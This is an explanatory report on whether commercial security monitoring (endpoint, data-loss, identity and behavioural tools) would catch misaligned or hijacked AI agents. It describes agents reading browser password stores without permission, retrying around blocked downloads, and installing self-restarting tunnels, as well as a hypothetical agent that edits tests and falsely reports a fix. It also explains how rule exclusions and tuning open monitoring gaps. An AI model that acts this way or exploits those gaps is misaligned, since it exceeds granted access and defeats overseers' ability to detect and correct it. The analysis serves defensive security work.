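# Will commercial cybersecurity incentives produce monitoring useful against misaligned AI?

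## What is the question, and what do the security tools involved do?

Security monitoring means recording what happens on an organisation's computers, accounts and networks and searching the record for signs of harm. Companies buy it mainly to catch outside attackers and, to a lesser degree, dishonest or careless staff. Many of them now also run AI agents, which are AI models that can use tools to do things such as run commands, call online services or edit files. An agent can do harm because an outsider has tricked it, or because the model itself pursues something that nobody wanted. The question is whether monitoring bought for other purposes also catches a misbehaving model, and whether ordinary demand for security will make it better at doing so.

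### A coding agent and a password store

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a company web page fails its tests. The page requires a login, and the agent has no password for it. The agent closes the developer's browser, opens the file where the browser keeps saved passwords, decrypts them and continues the job. Nobody asked it to do this, and the file also holds the developer's logins for the payroll system and the company's cloud account. Which of the company's existing tools would raise an alert?

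Parts of this story have happened. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) covers seven days of June 2026 on Windows computers running the security company's software. In one case, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used a popular browser automation add-on that decrypted the browser's stored credentials. In another, Claude shut down browser processes and then started a script that read the browser's credential stores. It also listed the logins in Windows Credential Manager. Somebody had started the agent with a setting that skips its requests for permission. Rules against credential theft accounted for 56% of all blocks triggered by AI agents' activity, counted by machine. Because this is a share of blocks, it doesn't show how often agents in general try to access password stores.

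Sophos judged that the browser add-on was "almost certainly benign" and was automating a browser session, as its makers intended. If so, the alert was a false positive, an alert about harmless activity. But the same trace on the same computer could come from a hijacked agent, one that an outsider has turned against its user, for example through instructions hidden in a web page (prompt injection). It could also come from misaligned AI, a model that pursues ends its developer and user did not intend.

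A model can be misaligned without hiding anything. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it warned in its documentation that the model could be "overly agentic" and take risky actions without first asking permission, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw*. For example, an agent might take passwords from a password store without permission to finish a task faster, and say so if asked. Covert misalignment, in which the model tries to hide what it is doing from its overseers, is more worrying.

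Security teams sort such possibilities with a threat model, a description of who or what may cause harm, and with what access, abilities and aims. The existing category closest to an AI agent is the insider threat, which is harm done by a person or system using access it was legitimately given. Huntress' *AI Agent Security Risks*, a guide from a company that sells security monitoring, defines an insider by access rather than job title, and argues that an agent able to read an inbox or run code on a computer qualifies. The label describes the agent's access well enough, but a misaligned model differs from a dishonest employee in ways that affect detection.

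### How the tools collect data and decide to alert

Automated detection relies on two methods, misuse detection and anomaly detection. A Tampere University security course describes misuse detection as searching the traces of activity for events already known to be malicious. Tampere University's *Analyse* describes anomaly detection, in which the system builds a picture of normal behaviour and raises an alert when events depart from it. Commercial products combine the two methods in different proportions.

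**Endpoint detection and response (EDR)** is software on a computer that records processes, files and connections and flags or blocks patterns typical of attacks. *The CISO Guide to Endpoint Control and Prevention (ECP)* (softwareanalyst, 2026) explains that, at its most basic, EDR logs when a program starts and when it writes a file, then matches those events to known attacker behaviour. Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint also collects network activity, logins, changes to system settings and data from the core of the operating system. Microsoft keeps the data for six months so that analysts can trace an attack back to its start. However, Microsoft states that the product is not meant to log every operation on a machine, and its sensor holds back large volumes of identical events.

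The step from raw events to an alert is easiest to follow in the case of passwords, because the theft of stored credentials is an old and well-described technique. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that most of the industry uses, has an entry for it. MITRE ATT&CK's *Credentials from Password Stores* (2020) lists dozens of criminal groups, state hackers and pieces of malware that have done it. A companion entry, MITRE ATT&CK's *Detect Credentials Access from Password Stores* (2025), sets out how to catch it:

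- On Windows, the system logs record which program started, which files it opened and which other programs' memory it reached into. The rule looks for a read of a credential store that coincides with the running of a program that does not normally go there.
- On a Mac, the company keeps a list of applications that may open the Keychain, Apple's password store, and chooses how many failed attempts should trigger an alert.
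- In a cloud service, the rule counts how many secrets an account fetches within a set time and compares that with the account's role.

Companies can adjust the lists and thresholds, so two companies with the same product can get different results from the same event. Sophos runs blocking rules, which stop an action that matches, and silent rules, which only track it. Nearly three quarters of the silent matches triggered by AI agents fell under evasion or "command and control", the category for an intruder's communication with a machine. Sophos attributes this to ordinary agent behaviour that overlaps with what attackers do, such as making network calls and launching other programs.

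EDR can flag activity that involves no malicious file. CyberProof, a security services company, describes an agent that went through a browser's password store twice within 15 minutes, with automatic approval switched on and no prompt to the user. Every program involved was legitimate, but the EDR product flagged the sequence because the calls to decrypt the store, the direct reads of the browser's login files and certain changes in memory together matched a known pattern of credential theft. EDR is therefore the tool most likely to react in the case of the developer's web page.

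**Data loss prevention (DLP)** software inspects data leaving an organisation and blocks data that someone has marked as sensitive or that the software recognises as sensitive. Microsoft's version, Purview, looks for keywords and patterns, such as the layout of a card number, then checks whether the match is valid and looks for supporting evidence in the nearby text. It also uses machine-learning classifiers. Companies write rules that combine the content of the data with the circumstances of the transfer. Microsoft's example is an email carrying 95 social security numbers to a recipient outside the organisation. When a rule matches, the software can show a warning, block the transfer, or block it unless the user gives a reason to override. The override is designed for a person at the keyboard. Microsoft advises customers to run new rules in simulation first, where they record matches without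 blocking anything, and to tune them until they no longer disrupt legitimate work.

DLP would probably not react while the agent read the developer's passwords, since nothing has yet left the computer. If the agent then pasted them into an outside website or emailed them, DLP would act only if the company had written a rule that covers passwords sent that way.

**Identity governance** systems decide, record and review which people and programs may access what, mostly before anyone uses that access. Microsoft describes its product as an answer to four questions: which users should have access to which resources, what they are doing with that access, whether controls are in place, and whether auditors can verify that the controls work. The system creates an account when the personnel database shows a new employee and removes it when the employee leaves. Someone who wants more access files a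 request, which for confidential customer data might need approval from a manager, the data's owner and a security risk officer. Reviewers regularly check whether people still need their access, and the system can limit administrators' strongest rights to the period when they need them.

A coding agent often has no entry of its own in such a system. As softwareanalyst points out, it runs commands with the developer's permissions. Its actions are therefore attributed to the developer, and governance would raise no alarm when it opened the developer's password store. Governance does determine what the stolen passwords give access to. If the developer never had standing access to payroll, the agent has not gained it either.

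**Behavioural analytics** tools learn an account's usual activity and flag departures from it. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)* explains how this works in Sentinel, the company's platform for security logs. Sentinel compares each action with the usual behaviour of the user, the user's peers and the whole organisation. It identifies peers from shared security groups and mailing lists, and gives small groups more weight because membership of a five-person team reveals more about someone's job than membership of the all-staff list. It scores each activity from 0 to 10, where 10 is the most abnormal. A failed login from a country where neither the user nor any close colleague has been before would score high. Splunk sells a similar tool, which measures features such as how often an account logs in and how much data it accesses, and turns deviations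 into a risk score.

One of the anomaly rules that Microsoft lists comes close to the case of the coding agent. It flags an account that fetches secrets from Amazon's cloud password vault for the first time, or unusually often. The rule uses Amazon's cloud logs, so it would miss the agent reading a file on the developer's laptop, but it could catch the agent's next step if the agent used a stolen login to collect more secrets from the cloud. Microsoft cautions that anomalies do not necessarily indicate malicious or even suspicious behaviour. Also, if the agent has worked under the developer's account for months, the activity that the tool treats as normal for that account already includes the agent's.

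### How an alert reaches a person

In larger organisations, alerts go to a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches for attacks and responds to them. *Building a Security Operations Centre (SOC)*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says the team's role is to limit the damage from attacks that have got past preventive controls. Its main tool is security information and event management (SIEM) software, which, according to the NCSC, collects logs from many sources, correlates them, checks them against rules and produces alerts for analysts to triage. Security products also group related alerts so that an analyst can handle them as one case. Microsoft's, for instance, combine alerts that share a technique or a suspected attacker into one "incident".

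An analyst then decides whether the incident is real, and if it is, the team isolates the computer, suspends the account or calls the user. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that 79% of SOCs work around the clock and that the most common team size is two to ten people. In the same survey, 85% of respondents named endpoint alerts as the main trigger for their response. The Western Australian Government's *Baseline for Security Operations* assumes that an organisation of 50 to 200 staff has two or three incidents a day, each taking about 15 minutes. Larger firms have far more to review. SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a sponsored paper that argues for more automation, gives the example of a mid-sized organisation with 4,500 alerts a day. At ten minutes each, these would take 750 hours, the work of nearly 94 analysts.

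AI agents already add to the alerts that analysts must review. Huntress describes an incident in which a user asked OpenAI's Codex to fix a slow machine. The user didn't know that criminals had already broken into it. Codex's commands looked enough like an attacker's to trigger detections of their own, and analysts had to separate the agent's activity from the criminals' by hand.

### Four tests for any monitoring tool

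"Would the company notice?" is too vague to judge a product by. It contains four narrower questions, and a tool can do well on one and badly on another.

1. **Does the tool see the action?** The data it collects must contain some trace of what the agent did. EDR has a trace of the opened password file. DLP has none until data moves.

2. **Does it recognise the action as wrong?** The Sophos rule stopped the browser add-on and was right to, by the company's own account, yet the activity was almost certainly harmless. Whether the agent had any business in the password store depends on what the developer asked for, and an endpoint log does not hold the request. The transcript does. A transcript is the record of an agent's instructions, messages and tool calls, together with its written reasoning where that is available. Some AI developers run software over that reasoning to look for signs of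 misbehaviour, a practice called chain-of-thought monitoring, and some newer security products also take in parts of the transcript.

3. **Does someone respond in time?** A blocking rule acts at once. An alert that waits for a person may not. On one computer with a coding agent that Elastic (2026) investigated, the endpoint software had logged suspicious activity from July 20, and two separate searches by analysts led to the machine on July 23. Three days may be quick for a slow-moving burglar. An agent with a set of working passwords can do a great deal in an hour.

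4. **Does the tool keep working if the monitored agent acts against it?** Security vendors expect some interference, because human attackers try it. Microsoft's list of anomaly rules includes one for the unusual deletion of firewalls and other defences. A model that merely blunders will rarely put a tool to this test, while a covertly misaligned one might do so early. The agent's permissions matter here, since an agent that works as an administrator can change more of the machinery around it than one with a narrow account of its own.

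A product that records everything without alerting anyone does not prevent harm, but investigators can use its records to reconstruct events afterwards.

### Two answers

The optimistic answer is that the same tools work against human attackers and misaligned AI. A stolen password poses the same threat whoever takes it, so a company that defends itself well against intruders and insiders has already bought most of what it needs against a misaligned model. "The controls that stop one stop the other," Ross McKerchar, the security chief of Sophos, wrote of human attackers and AI agents in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* (2026), after agents under test had broken into outside companies' systems.

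The pessimistic answer is that buyers will pay only to prevent harm to themselves. A company will pay to stop an agent from leaking its customer list or deleting its database, but much of the possible harm from misaligned AI is an externality, meaning it falls on people other than those who decide how much to spend on preventing it. On this view, the market will supply good monitoring for misbehaviour that costs buyers money, and little for the rest.

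## How does a misaligned AI differ from the attackers these tools were built for?

Ross McKerchar's claim that the same controls stop human attackers and AI agents holds only to the extent that the two behave alike. A misaligned model has something in common with all three threats that vendors design for: outside hackers, dishonest employees and, more recently, hijacked AI agents.

| | Outside hacker | Human insider | Hijacked agent | Misaligned model |
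|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of access** | Breaks in or uses a stolen login | The employer grants it | The user grants it to the agent, then an outsider steers the agent | The user or employer grants it |
| **Number of actors** | Many in the world, few inside one company at a time | Usually one, sometimes a small group | Every agent that reads the planted instructions | Potentially every running copy of the model |
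| **Speed** | Human pace, faster with automated tools | Human pace, sometimes over years | Machine pace | Machine pace |
| **Do copies share the flaw?** | No, people differ in motive and skill | No | Yes, but it matters only for agents that meet the instructions | Yes, since all copies come from the same training |
| **Does punishment deter?** | Sometimes, though many hackers are beyond the reach of the police | Often | Not the agent, possibly the outsider | Not in any way a company could rely on |
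| **What the harm looks like** | An intrusion | An intrusion, a leak, fraud or bad work | Mostly an intrusion | An intrusion or ordinary work |
| **Past cases** | Many, with public catalogues of methods | Decades of cases, minus those nobody caught | A growing number | Many in tests, few in real use |

### Where the four differ

A hijacked agent and a misaligned one can leave the same trace, as in the password case. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "agentic insider threat" for an agent that acts against human intent because of goals it learned in training. Classifications built around types of attack tend to misclassify this case because nobody is attacking. A hijacked agent has read planted instructions, which software that scans incoming web pages and emails may catch. If the outsider wants data, the agent also has to send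 it out, and a defender can look for that transfer. When the model itself is at fault, the user's instructions may be innocent and there may be no outsider. In that case, neither search finds anything.

Human and AI insiders may also become harmful at different times. Most known human insiders became harmful only after joining, according to *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a comparison of human and AI insiders by a former head of the British government's protective security agency and a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. An employer can in principle notice that change, but a model may already have its fault from training, leaving no change to notice. Martin and Mercer add that a model can change in use, for example because well-meaning developers keep editing its prompts.

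Many security controls depend on colleagues rarely sharing a motive for betrayal. According to *What's worse, spies or schemers?* by Redwood Research, a group that studies how to use AI safely even if it is misaligned, it is very unlikely that even 10% of a company's employees are spies. A randomly chosen colleague who reviews a spy's work is therefore probably honest. A company can't assume that the reviewer is honest when it is another copy of a misaligned model.

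Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check each other's output. This probably helps, but less than the number of vendors implies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make similar mistakes, and that this affects setups where one model judges another. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance predicts. However, these studies measured mistakes, and models that make the same mistakes don't necessarily have the same goals.

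Copies of a model that share a flaw don't necessarily all misbehave at once. Google DeepMind tested its Gemini models in 17 simulated work settings designed to give them reasons for sabotage, and *Gram* (2026) reports that they misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. The rate could be quite different in ordinary use, but the result shows that a flaw common to every copy can lead to misbehavior in only a small share of runs.

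*Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 600 security chiefs by the vendor Trellix, in which detection and response took 15 hours on average. That is fast compared with the two decades that Robert Hanssen, an FBI official, spent spying for Moscow, but it is too slow for an AI agent.

Deterrence works on staff because they can lose their jobs or their liberty. US government policy requires employees with security clearances to sign an agreement acknowledging that their agency monitors their computer activity and may use it against them in criminal proceedings, according to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011). A model has no job or liberty to lose. Martin and Mercer list deterrence among the measures against human insiders, but for AI they aim it at outsiders who might tamper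 with a model. A developer can retrain or withdraw a misbehaving model, but this is more like a repair than a penalty.

Misaligned AI also offers far fewer past cases to learn from. Investigators of human insiders can study Hanssen, Edward Snowden, Chelsea Manning and many others, and new cases keep appearing. In October 2026, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) covered an alleged attempt to make secret recordings at OpenAI. Still, Martin and Mercer call the evidence on insiders "flimsy" for both humans and AI, partly because the most skilled human insiders may never be found.

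Most of the evidence about models comes from tests. In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 leading models in simulated scenarios. Models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes resorted to blackmail or helped with corporate espionage when their goals required it. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use, in a summary reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). By August 2026, at least one serious incident had occurred outside a simulation, the intrusion by OpenAI's models into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, 2026) describes it as accidental on OpenAI's part.

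### Fixed limits and human review

Companies protect themselves from outsiders and insiders in quite different ways. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, bases an argument about AI on this difference in *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* (2025).

Security against outsiders relies mainly on fixed technical limits. For example, nothing a person types into a Facebook post should ever show them a stranger's private messages, and no code a customer runs on Amazon's cloud should ever open another customer's files. Software enforces these limits without anyone reviewing what users did, which is the only practical approach when there are so many users. It works because users need only a few well-defined kinds of access.

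Facebook's engineers need much more access than its users do. Some can directly access machines that hold user data, and all of them could slip something harmful into the code they write. The company therefore has engineers check each other's work. Several must approve a sensitive command, and a colleague reads new code before it runs anywhere near private data. This is expensive, but there are far fewer engineers than users. Engineers also can't keep probing the defences until something works, because anyone caught trying may be fired or arrested.

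Shlegeris acknowledges that the security approaches for outsiders and employees overlap. Security staff investigate odd events in the hope of catching hackers, and companies build restricted tools so that engineers can do most of their work through a few known-safe actions. But he thinks security staff at AI companies are preparing for the wrong situation. When they plan for AIs that work as engineers and researchers, they often imagine small, locked-down systems like those used to contain outsiders. He guesses that AIs will need an employee's wide access to do an employee's job, but says he isn't sure.

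If he is right, AI "combines the hard parts of both problems". Agents, like staff, would have access too broad for fixed limits to contain. They would also outnumber the people responsible for them, as a website's users do, so humans could not practically review everything they did.

Several commenters with experience running corporate computer systems disputed the post's premise about access. One wrote that most software companies don't give every developer full control of the live servers and the customer database, even though a team could release features faster that way. Another noted that companies guard their databases mostly against accidents rather than malice, because a junior developer could wreck one with a single mistaken command. A former systems administrator described a separation that is already fairly common in large companies, where the administrators who run most of the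 systems ideally have no access to the ones that log their actions. The same commenter proposed a similar boundary between the hardware that runs a model and the tools the model uses.

Agents may also be able to work under restrictions that staff would not accept. A person who had to ask permission each of the thousand times they repeated a step would quit, but an agent could request access for each task, down to particular rows and columns of a database, and lose very little time. One commenter guessed that a company could get at least 80% of the benefit of an internal AI with no more than 20% of the access.

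Companies also have an incentive to divide work among their AI agents. If one of 100 developers keeps pushing insecure code, the company can dismiss that person and lose 1% of the team. If one of 100 copies of a model that share everything does the same, any remedy affects all 100. Giving agents separate roles and permissions can at least confine the disruption.

These replies weaken Shlegeris's argument about access more than his argument about numbers. They show that companies don't have to give agents broad access, though they may well do so. Another participant in the discussion expected firms to prefer agents that handle a whole job, because they are cheaper and easier to build. Current practice partly supports this. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust says that organisations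 are deploying agents with broad and often persistent permissions. In the Sophos case, where an agent read the browser's passwords, somebody had switched off its requests for permission.

Giving agents separate roles also doesn't make them independent of each other. One commenter observed that an accountant and an electrician would struggle to agree on a scheme to defraud their client, but would find it much easier if they shared a brain. Even a commenter who saw role-based limits as a natural extension of corporate practice expected them to be insufficient against a strong misaligned AI.

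### Does the official definition of an insider fit?

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, took the comparison with insiders to the US government in June 2026. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reduces the official definition of insider risk to two elements: an insider has authorised access to information, systems or other resources, and takes actions that can damage national security. US policy covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so nobody has to settle whether a model has intentions before counting it as a risk.

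Models clearly meet the condition on access. The US military now runs them on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has had more than 1.3 million users. The memo's evidence of harmful actions comes mostly from research settings, in which models have leaked information, attempted blackmail, sabotaged work and tried to copy themselves elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues match each behaviour to a category in the government's existing rules, such as unauthorised disclosure or virtual sabotage. They acknowledge that adversarial tests don't establish how a model will behave once deployed.

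The memo then describes a "coverage gap". Most insider-risk rules define an insider as a person or as personnel. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises American companies as well as agencies, does the same. Its *Defining Insider Threats* defines an insider as "any person who has or had authorized access" to an organisation's resources. CISA revised its main guide to insider threats on September 9, 2026, three months after the memo. The new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, but does not cover AI systems as insiders.

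In October, CISA and two other federal agencies listed ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting and responding to incidents with rogue AI agents (Townsend 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). Companies have been quicker to treat agents as insiders. Google published a framework in June that calls them "potential insider threats" (Rowe 2026, *New Google Framework Dubs AI Agents as 'Potential Insider Threats'*), and most companies in the Trellix survey counted agents as insiders.

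The gap is probably narrower for monitoring than for the rest of an insider programme. Federal policy already directs agencies to monitor user activity on all classified networks, and an agent working under an employee's account would leave traces there however the policy defines an insider. But the policy also directs analysts to combine those traces with background investigations, foreign travel, financial disclosures and, where applicable, polygraph results, none of which exists for a model. Martin and Mercer propose rough substitutes, such as treating a developer's published test results as a CV, but they note that a model has no criminal record to check.

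Pistillo and colleagues go further than the definition by calling the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind, and their conclusion applies the phrase to the models themselves. Two rows of the table support them, because a model gets its access the way an employee does and a leaked file does the same damage whoever leaked it. The phrase is wrong on numbers, speed, shared flaws, deterrence and past cases, and each of these differences makes the model harder to handle with methods developed for staff. For example, Microsoft's Sentinel compares an account with its peers. If those peers are copies of the same model with the same fault, their behaviour may make the fault look normal.

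Other differences favour the defender. Kelly (2025) spent more than two decades at the FBI. In *Control & Computer Security*, a public conversation with Shlegeris, he says it would be highly unusual to test whether a randomly chosen employee could be induced to hand over secrets. Investigators need grounds for suspicion and must avoid entrapment. An AI model, he points out, "doesn't have constitutional rights". Testers can stage as many temptations for a model as they like and, as Redwood Research notes, erase its memory between attempts. They can also control what it learns about the outside world, whereas a spy can go home and plan in private. Catching one spy may leave others in place, but researchers who catch a misaligned model once can run follow-up experiments on it.

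The memo's first recommendation, to test models adversarially in the conditions where they will work, takes advantage of this difference. So the phrase supports bringing models into insider programmes, but it is a poor guide to what those programmes should do. Redwood Research takes a similar view, that defences against spies won't suffice against misaligned models but many of them can be extended. Most of the advantages, however, belong to the model's developer. A company that rents a model can run some tests, but it can't retrain the model and will rarely have staff who know how to investigate one.

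### Harm that looks like an intrusion and harm that looks like work

When the coding agent working on the web page that fails its tests opens the browser's password file, it does what a thief would do. But it could instead leave the passwords alone, change the test so that the broken page passes, and report that it has fixed the problem. Editing tests is part of its job, it uses only the access that the developer gave it, and no data leaves the computer. The only harm is that the page is still broken and the report is false.

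Stealing credentials, copying data out, gaining extra permissions and switching off monitoring all look like intrusions. A company can forbid them in advance without knowing what task an agent will be doing. Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* uses the term "internal security invariants" for well-defined properties that an AI company needs to preserve, such as its monitoring system always covering the agents it uses internally, and treats violations of them as a separate category of threat. Such rules apply in much the same way whether a hacker, a spy or a model breaks them, and McKerchar's claim is strongest here.

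Subtly wrong code, deliberately weak research and misleading reports look like ordinary work. Researchers have begun to study them in AI development, where they might matter most. *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT: Sabotage Evaluations for Automated AI R&D* examines whether agents doing machine-learning engineering can sabotage the models they build, underperform on purpose or undermine oversight.

*Research Sabotage in ML Codebases* tested whether reviewers could detect sabotage in the code of nine research projects. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), there were 11 sabotaged versions, each with a small change that reversed an important result. Neither leading AI models nor people with AI assistance could find the sabotage reliably. One model, Gemini 3.1, flagged nearly everything as suspicious, which is of little use to a reviewer. All of them could read the code and knew that someone might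 have tampered with it. Endpoint software that records only which program wrote to which file has much less information.

Human insiders can also do bad work on purpose, but CISA's examples of sabotage are mostly things somebody would soon notice, such as damaged equipment or deleted code that stops normal operations. Code review, testing and audits can catch less obvious bad work, but companies developed them mainly to find honest mistakes. Engineering or finance departments usually run these checks, so an alert about a flawed calculation has no obvious route to the security team.

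An honest mistake and a deliberate one can also look identical. Google DeepMind attributed many of the cases in its Gemini tests to "overeagerness", where a model pursued its goal or played its role too enthusiastically. Someone can repair a bug without knowing whether it was deliberate, but they need to know before deciding whether to keep using the model, because a deliberate fault would cast doubt on everything that other copies of the model had written.

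Some harm looks like ordinary work at first and like an intrusion later. This happens when an agent hides a weakness in a program and a person or another agent later exploits it. Code review could catch the weakness when it is written, but security tools may not be able to detect it until the code runs, which could be months later and on another company's computers.

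## Which misbehaviour can endpoint, data-loss and identity tools see?

The security tools that companies already own usually catch harm by AI agents if it looks like an intrusion, but miss it if it looks like ordinary work. But endpoint software can miss an obvious theft because someone has exempted the agent from the rule, and a simple limit on access can prevent harm that no tool would have recognised.

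### Endpoint software and a tunnel that restarts itself

Intruders usually want to be able to get back into a computer, so many install software that starts whenever the machine does, a technique known as persistence. An AI agent might do the same for an innocent reason, such as keeping a test server running, or, if it is misaligned, to keep a program running after the developer has closed the session.

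The case Elastic investigated in July 2026 shows how EDR handles this. On a developer's Mac, Claude Code opened a command shell, which logged in to a web dashboard and fetched spending figures. The session also opened a tunnel, a connection that lets people on the internet reach a program on the Mac. It then wrote configuration files to reopen the tunnel after a restart, and set up a "watchdog" that ran every minute.

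The endpoint software recorded these steps as ordinary events: a program started, a file changed, a connection opened. It also recorded each program's ancestry, the chain of programs that had led to its launch. The ancestry led back to Claude Code, and a rule called "Persistence via GenAI Tool" fired. Other rules flagged the unusual web addresses. No single rule covered the whole sequence, so analysts had to reconstruct it.

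Elastic concluded that the data could fit either a developer running a private dashboard with an agent's help or something more serious. EDR had recorded the actions and raised alerts, but it had not recorded what the developer had asked for.

Some cases need less interpretation. On another computer, a Cursor agent tried to copy decrypted passwords and login tokens out of the Mac's Keychain, and the endpoint software blocked the attempt.

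Suppose a developer asks an agent to tidy up the code that handles customer logins, and the agent removes the line that locks an account after ten wrong passwords. EDR records that the agent's program wrote to a file in the project folder. It would record the same thing if the agent had done the job properly, so a detection rule has nothing to match.

*ADR* (2026), which describes a detection system for companies' AI agents, argues that EDR provides good data on files, programs and connections but lacks the context to show why an action happened. It concludes that EDR can't distinguish an agent stealing credentials from one saving a configuration file. This is too strong for credentials, because rules can react to the access itself, but it's right about the login code.

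*AgentSight* (2025) traces the problem to how agents work. An agent's purpose comes from a request in ordinary language, which the model turns into commands as it runs, whereas the purpose of conventional software is written into source code that someone can read beforehand. The events that an agent's commands produce are also mixed with those from everything else the computer is doing.

Collecting the request alongside the events would help, and the ADR system does this by reading the session files that coding agents keep on the computer. But in the login example, the request would be "tidy up the login code" and the event would show an edit to that code, so somebody would still have to read the code.

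EDR also misses some activity regardless of the intent behind it. *Detecting Agentic AI on Endpoints Before Data Exfiltration*, an advisory from the insider-risk software vendor DTEX, reports that the company's endpoint sensor can't observe activity inside a container, a sealed-off environment in which some people run agents. In DTEX's tests, however, agents in containers sometimes left clearer traces than agents installed directly on the computer, because the programs that managed the container ran outside it.

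### What a week of alerts from Sophos shows

Sophos's data covers a week of activity on many Windows computers in June 2026. Of the hits on blocking rules that were linked to AI agents, 56.2% were for credential access and 28.8% were for execution, which means running code in ways typical of attackers. The third-largest category, at 4.1%, was attempts to run programs with a poor or limited reputation in Sophos's data, none of which appeared malicious.

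Sophos counted machines rather than events, so one agent that triggered a rule a hundred times on one laptop would not distort the figures. The credential rule with the most hits, 42.6% of the credential total, triggers when a program uses Windows' own encryption service to decrypt logins saved in a browser.

Agents also trigger rules by trying again after a failure. In one case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download Python from its official website using a Windows utility that attackers often misuse, and Sophos's software blocked it. Codex tried several variations and, about ten minutes after the first attempt, switched to a second utility, which another rule blocked. Changing tactics after a block used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script, Sophos notes, but harmless agents now do it routinely.

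The study shows that agents trigger unmodified rules written to detect attackers. For actions such as unlocking saved passwords, this supports McKerchar's claim that the same controls work on both attackers and agents.

The study gives no rate per agent, because Sophos doesn't publish the number of machines running agents, or the number of agents or tasks.

Sophos also didn't confirm that any of the agents was misaligned. In one case its software stopped Cursor from placing a file in the folder of programs that Windows starts automatically, but Sophos couldn't tell what the file was for without its contents. The data comes from one vendor's customers and contains only actions that matched a rule, so it can't show what the rules missed. Sophos calls it a first pass and says the change in what its rules catch is "not large yet".

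### How honest agents weaken the rules

Blocking legitimate work interrupts developers, and false alerts take up analysts' time, so vendors and customers tune their rules to reduce both. They did this long before AI agents existed, but agents have made tuning harder because so much of their legitimate work resembles an attack.

Some adjustments remove much more from view than others. Elastic's *Tuning prebuilt detection rules* suggests lowering the risk score of alerts about authorised activity, which keeps the alerts but takes them out of the urgent queue. It also explains how to exclude a particular computer, program or user from a rule, so that the rule no longer produces alerts about it.

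Exclusions can also stop a security tool from recording activity. SonicWall's *CrowdStrike (CS): Exclusions* lists the options in CrowdStrike's widely used EDR product. One switches off a single behavioural detection. Another stops the sensor from collecting most events for files in a trusted location. SonicWall advises "extreme caution" with this option because the software will neither record nor stop an attack there. Investigators can still reconstruct what an agent did if a company has only silenced an alert, but they may have almost no evidence if it has switched off collection.

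Sophos has already adjusted one detection rule to reduce false positives from AI agents. It wrote the rule more than five years ago to catch attackers who disguise their commands with a certain kind of formatting, but agents now write commands with similar formatting for harmless reasons.

An exemption has to refer to something the software can identify, such as the agent's program, digital signature, folder or account, and these stay the same when the model is misaligned. If a vendor exempts Claude Code from a rule because thousands of legitimate sessions set it off, the exemption also covers a session in which the model is pursuing something other than its assigned task. If the vendor builds the exemption into its product, every customer has the same gap in monitoring, and the gap applies to every copy of the misaligned model.

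Sophos says vendors should tune some rules for agents known to be good but keep others in force, because the behaviour they detect is dangerous no matter who or what is behind it. It says defenders have good reason to flag actions such as unlocking browser passwords, listing the contents of Windows' credential store and writing to startup folders.

The Hacker News (2026) says companies can relax rules about downloads and oddly formatted commands when a known agent is working in its usual folder or downloading from a reputable site, but should leave the rules on credentials unchanged. It also recommends using central settings to disable the mode in which Claude Code skips permission requests. Elastic similarly warns analysts not to close serious alerts automatically just because Claude or Cursor started the program that triggered them.

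This division makes sense, and vendors have a commercial reason to follow it. Their customers fear that criminals will steal passwords, so they will probably tolerate rules that occasionally interrupt an agent. But an agent's normal work includes some access to secrets. Elastic found that Claude Code reads its own login token from the Mac's Keychain, which its documentation describes as expected. A careless exemption for this behaviour might cover the whole Keychain instead of only that token.

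Rules on downloading and running code are the most likely to be relaxed, and a misaligned agent could use these actions for many kinds of harm besides stealing passwords.

One Elastic rule, which Elastic (2026) last updated on November 25, looks for alerts on programs that a known AI agent started. It raises a critical alert when one agent's programs trigger two or more different kinds. The count excludes nine kinds of alert, including two about AI tools accessing credentials. Elastic gives no reason for the exclusion, which affects only this grouping. For customers who still get too many alerts, Elastic suggests excluding detections known to be safe and allowing approved automation.

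The guidance lists prompt injection, malicious add-ons and compromised software as possible causes of such alerts. It tells analysts to check recently installed extensions and search the agent's conversation history for planted instructions. These are good ways to look for a hijacking, but if the model itself is at fault, an analyst may find nothing and conclude that the alert was a false positive.

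### Data loss prevention and a patent application

DLP works best on information with a fixed form. Microsoft Purview's document fingerprinting feature, for example, recognises documents based on a standard template. To protect its patent applications, a company uploads the blank form. The software converts the form's pattern of words into a short code, stores only the code, and checks outgoing documents against it.

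The company sets how much of the text must match, from 30% to 90%, or requires an exact match. A low threshold catches nearly every real application but also flags many harmless documents. Raising it reduces these false alarms but causes the tool to miss more applications.

Suppose an agent tries to email a completed patent form to someone outside the company. The software scans the attachment, finds the form's fingerprint and applies the company's rule, which can block the email regardless of the agent's motive, as with a refused login.

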